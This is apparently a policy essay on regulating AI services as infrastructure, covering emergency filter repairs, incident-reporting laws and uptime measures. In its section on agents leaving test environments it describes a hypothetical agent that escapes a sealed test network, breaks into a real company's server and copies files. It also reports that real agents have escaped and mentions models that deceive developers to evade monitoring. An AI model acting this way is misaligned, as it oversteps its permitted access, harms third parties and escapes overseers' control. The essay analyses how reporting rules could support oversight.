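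The rollback should cover only verified hospitals and poison centres, while the public keeps the stricter filter, because undoing the change for everyone would let the nerve agent requests through again. It should also happen quickly. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models that judge search results, found that going back to an older version could cause more regressions than a successful upgrade had. Customers will have had little time to adapt to a change that lasted only three hours.

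The table compares this route with a rule that makes the provider wait 60 days for approval. It assumes ten people a day get a dangerous answer until the provider repairs the filter.

| | Emergency route | 60-day approval |
|---|---|---|
| When the repair reaches users | 6 hours after the researcher's report | At least 60 days after the report |
| When the regulator hears of it | Within a day after release | Before release |
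| When the provider finishes its full tests | Within a week after release | Before release |
| Dangerous answers before the repair | 2 or 3 | About 600 |
| Hospital questions wrongly refused | About 21 | None, if the review catches the error |

The emergency route is clearly better here, even if the true number of dangerous answers is far lower. A doctor whose question gets refused can look up the answer or call a colleague, but nobody can take back instructions for making a nerve agent once a model has given them out.

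The provider still has to retrain the model, because it will answer any request that gets past the new filter. Safety retraining would normally wait for approval, though the filter would not. A 60-day review is much less dangerous once the filter is working, and it gives the provider time to look for side effects and hospitals time to test the new version.

Some flaws are too urgent to wait for the usual review of retrained weights, and a filter can't catch them. For example, a model might sometimes give slightly wrong drug doses that look just like correct ones. The provider could roll back to an earlier version if that version doesn't have the same flaw. Otherwise, the regulator could allow an emergency release of retrained weights after the full set of safety tests and a review lasting days instead of months. Hospitals should be able to refuse the new weights and switch to a fallback,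 since they would have had almost no time to test them.

Providers might label ordinary changes as emergencies to avoid waiting for approval. To discourage this, the regulator could require a senior official at the provider to sign each emergency change, and could publish how often each provider makes one. A provider that makes emergency changes every week either has a very unreliable model or is avoiding review, and the regulator should investigate in both cases.

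## What would have to be reported, and how fast?

A regulator can't check an emergency repair or order an unsafe model withdrawn unless it knows something went wrong. The provider usually finds out first, and it may lose customers by admitting a fault. In other essential industries, companies must by law report certain failures within a fixed time.

Lawmakers who write a reporting duty have to choose a trigger (the event that a company must report), a deadline, a recipient, a schedule for follow-up reports, and rules on who else may read the reports. When the time limit starts can matter more than how long it is. A company that must report within three days of suspecting a break-in may have to report sooner than one that must report within a day of confirming it.

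### Cyberattacks

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to apply a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), to AI companies. The law requires a covered company to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" the incident occurred. CISA can't set a shorter deadline. A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was otherwise too minor to report. A company must also update its incident report when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

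These duties don't bind any company yet, because they begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could run until 30 December. Meanwhile, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The final text isn't public, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, so any description of its scope has to rely on the statute and the 2024 proposal.

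Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the proposal covered every company in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. The largest AI providers would probably fall under it as part of the information technology sector even if no president created an AI sector, which removes one of the practical reasons for creating one.

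For AI, the main weakness is in what triggers a report. King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* quotes the proposed definition, under which a cyber incident jeopardises information or a computer system "without lawful authority". A provider that breaks its own service with a bad update is authorised to change that service, so it would not have to report the failure.

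Customers could owe reports as well. The statute requires CISA to include, among reportable incidents, disruptions caused by an attack on a cloud company or another supplier. If attackers took down a model, both the provider and each hospital that lost a substantial service might have to report. But an operator may not realise that a model's failure has affected its work if its staff use AI tools without approval. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers at 27 Australian infrastructure operators, and those at 26 described such use.

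If a company doesn't report, CISA can ask it for the information and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court. The U.S. Code gives companies that do report some protection by exempting their reports from freedom of information requests and limiting how regulators can use the contents to punish them.

### Outages

Telephone companies have to report outages whatever the cause. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications networks, adopted a common threshold for different kinds of network in 2004, according to the Federal Register (2004). An outage generally counts if it lasts at least 30 minutes and potentially affects at least 900,000 user-minutes:

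user-minutes = users potentially affected × length of the outage in minutes

An outage that cuts off 30,000 people for 30 minutes just reaches the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that cuts off ten million people for 20 minutes adds up to 200 million user-minutes, over 200 times the threshold, but the company doesn't have to report it under this test because it lasted less than 30 minutes. An AI regulator that copied the formula should probably drop the 30-minute minimum for very large outages.

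eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, which contains the current rules, requires reports in stages. Within 120 minutes of discovering an outage, a traditional telephone company must send the FCC a short notice with the time, place, effects and a contact. It has 72 hours to send a fuller report and 30 days to send a final one, and an authorised person must swear that the final report is accurate. The company can withdraw a notice it sent by mistake, so it has little reason to wait until it is certain. Internet telephone companies usually get 24 hours for the first notice, and only a complete loss of service counts under their version of the 900,000 user-minute test.

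Emergency call centres learn of outages sooner than the FCC does. A company whose outage could affect a 911 centre must tell the centre within 30 minutes of discovering it and send a first update no more than two hours later. The message must include what the company knows about the likely effects, the cause and the expected repair time. Hospitals that depend on an AI model need much the same information when it fails.

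User-minutes are a poor measure for AI in one respect, because a growing share of requests comes from software agents instead of people. The FCC uses a better measure for the switches that connect telephone networks. Companies count blocked calls and report any outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and blocks 90,000 calls. An AI provider could count failed requests instead.

Electricity companies have even less time. They must file a disturbance report, Form DOE-417, with the Department of Energy within an hour of an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts of demand for more than 15 minutes. They have six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for an hour or longer. Under a separate NERC standard, they have one hour to report a cyberattack that compromised or disrupted certain grid systems, and until the end of the next day to report a failed attempt. The deadlines are short because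 the department and grid operators may need to act while the disturbance is still spreading.

In the European Union, a 2022 directive called NIS2 covers both attacks and accidents. A company in a covered sector must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning can be very short, and in it the company mainly has to say whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries might be affected. For cloud companies, EU rules count an incident as significant if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes.

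### Rules written for AI

The AI-specific rules mostly set longer deadlines and cover a narrower range of incidents. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. Providers can show compliance in other ways, as the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code.

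The reporting deadline depends on the harm. In the copy of the code on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, a provider has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious damage to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report describes the harm, the model's role and the provider's response, and an analysis of the root cause can come later.

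Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the code for leaving the reporting criteria unclear. The Commission has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers Article 73, a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems such as some medical tools. The European Commission (2025) said the draft did not cover Article 55.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

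California's definition of an incident is narrow. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists harm from a catastrophic risk and, if someone dies or is injured, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

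| Rule | What triggers a report | First report | Follow-up | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | Substantial cyber incident, or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a payment | Updates until the incident is resolved | CISA |
| FCC outage rules | 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes | 2 hours for most telephone companies | 72 hours and 30 days | FCC |
| Form DOE-417 | Large loss of power, among other events | 1 or 6 hours for the losses described above | Update within 72 hours | Department of Energy |
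| NIS2 | Significant incident, with or without an attacker | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a month after that report | National authority or response team |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Every four weeks, then 60 days after it is resolved | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No deadline set | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency |
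| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No deadline set | New York Department of Financial Services |

The infrastructure rules require a company to report first what has stopped working, which it can often establish within an hour. Establishing whether a model caused a particular harm, as the AI rules require, can take weeks. This is a fair reason to allow more time for the full report, but not to wait days before reporting that something has happened.

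### A total outage

Suppose a provider makes a faulty change to its own servers, and its service fails for two hours while five million people are using it. The outage involves no attack and no injuries.

Under telecom rules this would be a very large outage, at 600 million user-minutes. If the provider discovered it after five minutes, it would not have to notify the regulator until five minutes after the service came back. A duty like the one to notify 911 centres would be more useful to a hospital, because the hospital would hear within 35 minutes of the failure and could switch to a fallback. Neither duty currently applies to AI providers. Grid companies would file only if the outage disrupted their own systems or cut off enough power.

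Under the proposed definition, CIRCIA wouldn't require the provider to report this outage, because the provider caused it. If a hacker had caused the same outage, the provider would have 72 hours to report it.

NIS2 could apply in Europe, because its broad definition of cloud computing probably covers a model sold over the internet. If it does, a two-hour outage would exceed the 30-minute limit, and the provider would have to send an early warning within 24 hours.

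A two-hour model outage would not trigger any of the AI-specific reporting deadlines. It may disrupt a power company, but the disruption is not irreversible, so the EU code's two-day deadline doesn't apply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't treat an outage as a critical safety incident. A regulator that wanted to set availability targets for AI would therefore need a new reporting rule to know whether providers were meeting them.

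### A silent fall in quality

Anthropic took weeks to find three bugs in how it ran Claude that made the model's answers worse in August and September 2025. According to the company's postmortem, the first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle longer texts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

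A second bug, which started on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was the numerical precision fault. Users started reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling these reports from the usual complaints and didn't begin the investigation that uncovered the bugs until late that month. It had fixed or rolled back most of them by mid-September.

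None of the reporting deadlines in the table would clearly have applied. The FCC counts "significant degradation" as an outage only when it affects a user's ability to set up and keep a connection, and Claude stayed online. CIRCIA would have required an attacker, and there was none. NIS2 is less clear. Its definition of an incident includes damage to the integrity of a service, but for cloud companies, the specific test for damaged integrity requires a suspected malicious act. The EU code and the state laws would have required a serious harm that someone could trace to the model. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would also not clearly have required a report unless it had seriously harmed somebody.

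If a million people had been using Sonnet 4 and the first bug had affected 0.8% of them at any time, it would have passed the threshold of 900,000 user-minutes in under two hours. But the bug was hard to notice. Under any duty that starts on discovery, a company that doesn't look very hard can report late or not at all, and even a careful company can take weeks to find this kind of fault.

A rule for reporting falling quality would also have to require evidence of the decline to be collected. The provider could run the same questions through the live service every hour, and the reporting period would begin when the error rate rose beyond an agreed margin. It could also begin when complaints from hospitals or other operators that depend on the service passed a set number. The provider should tell operators before it knows the cause, so that they can check the answers they recently received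 while engineers look for the bug.

### An agent that leaves its test environment

For a harder case, suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The model works as an agent in a sealed network of dummy machines. It finds a way out, breaks into a real company's server and copies some files. The developer notices the next morning and shuts the model down, and nobody is hurt.

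Under CIRCIA, the victim would have to report the break-in if it belonged to a covered sector and the break-in was substantial. The duty falls on a company that "experiences" an incident, and the developer's own systems may be unharmed. The statute also excludes good-faith hacking requested by the system's owner, an exclusion that would cover the dummy machines but not the real server. So the developer, which knows what happened, might not have to tell CISA anything, while the victim may not realise that an AI was responsible. NIS2 has much the same weakness. The telecom and grid reporting deadlines would apply only if the intrusion caused a large enough failure.

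Under *California SB 53* (2025), the only likely trigger for a report is deception, because no one was injured. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The developer could say that this was such a test, although a test of hacking isn't necessarily a test of deception. The state would have a better case if the agent had hidden its activity from the people monitoring it. The law also lists a model "evading the control" of its developer as one route to catastrophe, so a successful escape could be evidence of a higher risk. If the law applied, the developer would have 15 days to report the incident. From 2027, New York would allow 72 hours if the incident met that state's own definition.

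The EU code looks much clearer. It lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, so the developer would have five days to report the attack after becoming aware of its model's involvement. If the agent had failed to break in, the developer would probably not owe a separate report, because the code mentions a "near miss" only as something to include, where relevant, in a report on a serious incident.

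But it is unclear whether EU law applies to an unreleased model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) said that the European Commission had questioned the two companies about how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, then reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

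Those lawyers have a good argument. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, no regulated model existed when the agent escaped, so there was no duty to report under Article 55.

The Commission can point out that the research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a stranger's server is operating in those conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, though, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The code has providers track serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that the duty begins before release. But a voluntary code can't extend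 the Act, and the companies could say they promised to report only incidents the Act already covered.

The Commission has a stronger case if the escaped agent used a version of a model already on sale. Developers often test a released model with its safeguards switched off, and the code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. A company would struggle to claim that a break-in was pure research if the agent ran on the same weights it sells to millions of Europeans. The case for the exemption is much stronger when nobody outside the company has used the model.

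The exemption makes sense for ordinary experiments, which can't hurt anyone outside the laboratory, but less so once a test has damaged someone else's computer. A model may also be more dangerous before release, when developers haven't finished adding its safeguards. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring a report whenever an agent gets access to an outside system without permission, whether or not the model is on sale. California already asks on its reporting form whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model.

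### Too many reports?

AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a panel held by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, where participants again heard that a utility may have to send several agencies separate reports on the same attack, each with its own deadline and definition. A large power company could have to file with the Department of Energy and the grid's information-sharing centre within an hour, with CISA within 72 hours, and with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that the attack matters to investors. The engineers who have the information for these reports are probably also trying to restore power.

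Under CIRCIA, a company doesn't have to report separately to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information in a similar time and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA. But the 2024 proposal didn't identify any existing rule that qualified, according to Fein and colleagues. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements.

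SB 53 has a similar clause that lets California accept reports under an equivalent federal law. CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify, because California requires the federal rule to address catastrophic risk from AI, while CIRCIA deals with cyberattacks of every kind. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several EU incident reports. This would spare companies some repeated filing but wouldn't by itself make the reporting triggers match.

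Regulators can also receive too many reports to read. CISA expected its proposed rule to cover 300,000 to 350,000 companies and produce about 25,000 reports a year, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *CISA Publishes Proposed Rule for Cyber Reporting*. That is almost 70 a day for an agency already short of staff. At CISA's town halls in June 2026, several speakers said the broad triggers would overwhelm it with reports of little value. Others worried that hackers would target a collection of records about companies' unfixed weaknesses.

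This objection is weaker for outages at frontier AI companies, because there are so few such companies. If five providers each reported two outages a week, the regulator would receive 520 reports a year. Near misses in testing could be more numerous, since a developer may run agents through thousands of tests a day. Separate reports of every attempt to break a rule would be useless. Monthly totals, with details of the few most serious cases, would probably be more informative.

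The FCC has kept its outage reporting system but cut some of the paperwork. In September 2025 it clarified when companies can stop filing ordinary outage reports because they are already reporting on a disaster (Federal Register, 2025). In May 2026 it voted to simplify the disaster reports too (FCC, 2026). On 30 June it stopped requiring final reports after disasters, as TLP's *FCC Publishes Report and Order to Modernize DIRS in Federal Register* (2026) explains. An AI regulator could likewise start by requiring reports on a fairly wide range of incidents, then drop the reports that nobody used.

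### What shared reports can achieve

In April 2014 a counter in the software that routed 911 calls in several American states reached its limit, and the system stopped assigning calls. More than 6,600 emergency calls failed over about six hours. The system had raised an alarm but gave it a low priority, so staff were slow to find the cause. The FCC investigated and published the fault, which let other companies check their own software for the same kind of limit. As with the Claude bugs, the machines were running and the failure was hard to see from inside.

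Aviation offers stronger evidence for reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of approach instruction and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots about the danger, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system for pilots and controllers to report such mistakes. NASA removes their names from the reports and sends warnings to the whole industry, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days.

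*AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) credits systematic reporting with helping make flying safer and notes that AI has no comparable widespread requirement. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from reporting. The Dulles crash is still good evidence that a warning kept inside one company can lead to deaths at another. An AI developer that discovers how an agent got out of a common kind of test environment is in much the same position as United was.

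Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. NASA receives reports from a huge number of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and rivals could often guess which one had filed a report. State agencies that see the FCC's confidential outage data may publish totals only if they combine data from at least four companies and nobody can identify any of them. If there were only five AI labs, a regulator following that rule could publish little more than a figure for the whole industry. California will face this problem soon, because its Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual reports on AI incidents from 1 January 2027.

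A regulator can keep reports confidential and still share some of what it learns. The FCC lets state and federal agencies with a proven need see outage reports, and those agencies can share the contents further during a specific public safety emergency. An AI regulator could similarly tell every developer how an agent escaped, without naming the company or publishing instructions that an attacker could use.

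The Commission's planned investigations might also lead companies to disclose less in future, if telling the public about an escape leads straight to a fine. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. Aviation's compromise would suit AI fairly well. A prompt report could reduce the penalty for an honest mistake, but it shouldn't protect a company that tested a dangerous agent recklessly. A company that hid an escape should face a heavier penalty than one that reported it.

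*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that reports of harm could help existing regulators act without new powers over AI, and could show where they do need new powers. For this to work, the reports have to reach the right regulator. CIRCIA requires CISA to pass reports to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. An AI law could do the same, so that a provider files once and the health or energy regulator gets a copy.

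The first notice could then be short enough to send during an emergency. For a large outage, the provider would warn dependent operators within 30 minutes and the regulator within two hours. If an agent broke into an outside system, the developer would tell the system's owner at once and the regulator within 24 hours, even if the developer didn't yet know how the agent got out.

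## How much uptime could a regulator demand?

Outage reports would let a regulator add up how long each provider's service had failed, and it could then set a minimum availability. The percentage converts easily into time:

time lost = (1 − availability) × length of the period

A year has 8,760 hours, so a service with 99.9% availability can be down for 8.8 of them. Each additional nine, as in 99.99%, cuts the allowed downtime to a tenth.

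| Availability | Failure allowed in a year | Failure allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 days | 36 hours |
| 99% | 88 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 44 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes | 26 seconds |

Whether a provider meets an uptime target also depends on the period over which uptime is measured. A provider with one eight-hour outage in a year would meet a 99.9% target measured yearly, but if the target were measured monthly, the outage would last 11 times longer than the downtime allowed for that month.

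### What AI providers achieve

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their availability on status pages. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses Claude, had worked for 99.17% of the previous 90 days. By 26 August, it reported 99.46%. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its own APIs between December 2025 and March 2026. The table shows how long each service would be down in a year at these rates.

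| Service | Period | Reported availability | Time lost at that rate over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 90 days to 10 June | 99.17% | 73 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to 26 August | 99.46% | 47 hours |
| claude.ai (chat) | 90 days to 10 June | 98.82% | 103 hours |
| claude.ai (chat) | 90 days to 26 August | 99.36% | 56 hours |
| Claude for Government | 90 days to 10 June | 99.92% | 7 hours |
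| Claude for Government | 90 days to 26 August | 100% | None |
| OpenAI APIs | December to March | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December to March | 99.91% | 8 hours |

On these figures, OpenAI's APIs failed for less than a fiftieth of the time that Anthropic's did, but the comparison isn't fair because the figures cover different months and the companies may count failures differently. OpenAI warns that it averages across all customers, models and types of error, so a particular customer's uptime may differ. Its API figure covers 12 components. If one of them failed for 12 hours and OpenAI weighted them all equally, the average would show one hour of failure.

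OpenAI's incident log looks less impressive than its uptime percentages. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents in about nine months. Many incidents on status pages are small, such as a few minutes of login trouble, but on 25 July the APIs, ChatGPT and the Codex programming tool all had problems at the same time. A regulator that wanted comparable figures would have to write the uptime formula itself, and preferably have someone outside the company send test requests.

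### What the contracts promise

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last changed in June 2026, promises that Gemini models will be available for 99.5% of each month. It promises 95% for models that Google plans to offer only briefly, an exception that was not in the May version.

Even 99.5% uptime is a weaker standard than it sounds, because Google counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests return a server error for at least five minutes in a row. A service that failed 4% of requests all month would score 100%, and so would one that failed completely for four minutes in every ten.

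Amazon sells access to several developers' models through a service called Bedrock, and promises 99.9% uptime in each region under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023). It averages the success rate over five-minute intervals and counts any interval in which the customer sent no requests as perfect. If a clinic uses a model for eight hours a day and the service fails for a tenth of that time, Amazon's formula gives 96.7%, although the clinic experienced 90%. Amazon also excludes failures caused by software that makes a model crash repeatedly or stop working, though these are probably the failures a hospital would most want covered.

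A provider that misses its target owes the customer a credit. If a hospital pays Google $10,000 a month and loses the service for a full day, it can claim $2,500 off future bills, but nothing for cancelled appointments. To get the credit, it must ask within 30 days and send log files.

Customers can sometimes buy a stronger uptime commitment. OpenAI offers 99.9% uptime to companies that reserve capacity in advance (*Scale Tier for API Customers*). Amazon set a 99.5% target for reserved access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier*, 2025). Anthropic used to sell a tier with a 99.5% target, but *Service tiers* lists it as available only to existing customers and not for the newest models. Other customers get "best-effort availability".

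Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic provides Claude "as available" and can suspend access if it reasonably believes there is a risk to the service, without accepting liability for the consequences. OpenAI can suspend access to prevent or end a "Security Emergency", though it promises to keep the suspension narrow. A regulator could strengthen the uptime promises in these contracts without removing the right to suspend, which a provider might need if it found that a model was dangerous.

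### How other infrastructure is held to account

Regulators of electricity and emergency calls rarely enforce a flat uptime percentage. They ask companies to plan for shortages, measure what customers experience, and remove weak points.

Grid planners in much of North America aim for no more than one day of shortage in ten years. FERC's *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011) approved a version of this standard for a region covering much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic. Planners work out how much spare generating capacity the region would need for the daily chances of a shortage to add up to 0.1 over a year. If all the risk fell on the 20 hottest days, for instance, each could have a 0.5% chance of a shortage (20 × 0.005 = 0.1).

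The one-day-in-ten-years standard counts days with a shortage, however short, and ignores fallen trees and broken wires, so it can't be converted into 99.97% uptime. It is also less strict than it looks. ReliabilityFirst (2008), the region's reliability body, quotes an earlier text under which shortages "shall not exceed one occurrence in ten years". The text that FERC approved requires planners to calculate and document the capacity they need, but it doesn't require anyone to build it. Congress has barred FERC from using reliability standards to order new power stations.

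For local power companies, regulators look at what happened to customers. One common measure is the System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI):

SAIDI = total customer-hours without power ÷ number of customers served

If 10,000 of a company's 100,000 customers lose power for five hours, the outage adds half an hour to its SAIDI, the average time a customer goes without power. SAIFI counts how many interruptions the average customer has. A regulator of AI would need both measures, because an agent that loses its model halfway through a task may leave the work in a mess, so ten short failures could do more harm than one long one.

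Storms, wildfires and other major events cut power to the average American customer for nearly nine hours in 2024, according to the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. Other causes typically add about two hours a year. With roughly 11 hours of outages, the average customer had power 99.87% of the time, which is below the 99.9% uptime known as "three nines".

State commissions often judge a company on the smaller figure, which excludes "major event days", meaning days when interruptions exceed a threshold based on the company's recent history. Excluding these days keeps a hurricane from hiding a trend. EIA's *Duration of power outages in Puerto Rico not caused by major events* (2026) reports that such outages lasted 19% longer in 2025 than in 2024.

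Under a simple 99.9% uptime target, a provider that took an unsafe model offline for 24 hours would use up nearly three years of allowed downtime, which would give it a reason to leave the model running. An AI regulator should therefore record safety withdrawals separately and ask for evidence of the danger, since a provider might otherwise describe an ordinary crash as a safety measure.

Emergency calls have the most useful rules for AI. In June 2012 a windstorm disrupted 77 emergency call centres in six states, and 17 of them lost service completely. Backup generators failed at two telephone exchanges in northern Virginia. The FCC responded with rules for the companies that carry 911 calls, and a senior officer must certify every year that the company has taken reasonable measures in three areas:

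- Circuits. The company traces the physical route of its critical 911 circuits, looking for any point where one failure would cut both the main line and its backup.
- Power. An exchange that directly serves a call centre needs 24 hours of backup power, and one that routes calls for several centres needs 72.
- Monitoring. The systems that watch the network must not all depend on one site or connection, or the company could lose sight of the network when it fails.

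A company can use an alternative if it explains why that is reasonable.

For AI, an engineer would follow a hospital's request through the network, the login check, the filters and the model, and ask what happens if each step fails. Recent outages suggest this would find weaknesses. On 28 April 2026, a fault that included login and authentication errors hit Anthropic's chat service, API and coding tool for 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). The fault also affected Claude for Government, so the separate government service still shared something with the others.

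In another incident, Google changed the settings of a safety filter that served every Gemini model. The filter broke down, and customers got errors for nearly two hours, according to a copy of Google's report on Pingoru, an outage-tracking site. When a filter breaks, a provider can block all requests or let them through unchecked. A strict uptime target rewards letting them through, so the rule should require a spare filter instead.

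### Are two providers enough?

A hospital can also improve its availability by using two providers. Suppose each works 99.5% of the time, which leaves about 44 hours of downtime a year, and they fail independently. Both would be down at once 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time, so the hospital would have service 99.9975% of the time and lose it for about 13 minutes a year.

But providers don't fail independently. If a tenth of each one's failures strike both at once:

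chance both are down = shared failures + (separate failures)²
= 0.0005 + 0.0045²
≈ 0.00052

Availability falls to about 99.95%, which leaves the hospital without service for 4.6 hours a year. Nearly all of that downtime comes from the shared failures. Adding a third provider that is also subject to them would reduce it by only about 11 minutes, whereas lowering the shared fraction of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would bring the total down to about 39 minutes a year.

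Nobody has published a reliable figure for the shared part, and a tenth is only an assumption, but shared causes certainly exist. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. A month earlier, a failure in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region disrupted many companies' services for most of a day.

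The fault can also lie in a tool that the model uses. In November 2026 a breakdown at Microsoft 365 stopped Claude from reading many customers' email and calendars for nearly 25 hours, according to Anthropic's incident log (2026). A hospital that switched to another model would still have needed Microsoft's servers to reach its email and calendars. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that AI also depends on energy and communications networks. Different providers may also use the same chips, with the same flaw in the driver software, or the same open-source programs to serve their models.

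A customer that buys from two companies may still depend on a single model or cloud. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A hospital that buys Claude through two clouds has some protection if one cloud fails, but none against a flaw in Claude's weights. Buying two different models in the same cloud region gives it some protection against a flaw in either model, but an outage in that region could stop both. The hospital can't tell which risks it has unless the providers disclose what they rely on.

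Switching takes time too. If the main provider's 44 hours of failure come as 44 one-hour outages, and the hospital needs five minutes to notice and switch each time, it loses another 3.7 hours a year.

### When is a model "up"?

Unlike a power socket, which mostly either works or doesn't, a model can be online and still answer slowly, give worse answers, or refuse questions that it answered yesterday. The bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 would barely have reduced its availability, because the service kept replying.

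Providers promise little about these failures. Google has a speed target for customers who reserve capacity, but only on three older Gemini 2.5 models. The target applies to the median speed, so almost half the answers in a given period could be very slow without breaching it. OpenAI makes no contractual promise about speed for GPT-6 Astra, even in its paid fast mode, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*. OpenAI's standard business terms of May 2025 entitle customers to notice and a chance to leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do.

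A regulator could measure usable answers instead of uptime:

usable answers = share answered × share of those on time × share of those good enough

A service that answers 99.9% of requests, 99% of them on time, with 98% of those good enough, gives a usable answer 96.9% of the time. The share of answers that are good enough is the hardest of these to measure. For a prescribing tool, that figure could come from the same hourly test questions that would reveal a silent fall in quality, with the tool's responses marked against answers approved by doctors.

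If every refusal counted as a failure, a provider could improve its score by answering requests for help making a nerve agent. A refusal should count as a failure only if experts have agreed that the model should answer the question, such as what dose of an antidote to give.

### Rationing

Providers also turn away requests when they run short of computing power or when a customer exceeds its quota. AWS returns a "503" error when a service is temporarily unavailable and a "429" when Amazon deliberately rejects a request to enforce a quota. Either error would leave a doctor without an answer, but the contracts treat them differently. Google doesn't count quota refusals as downtime. Amazon counts only "500" errors, so on a literal reading even a 503 might not qualify.

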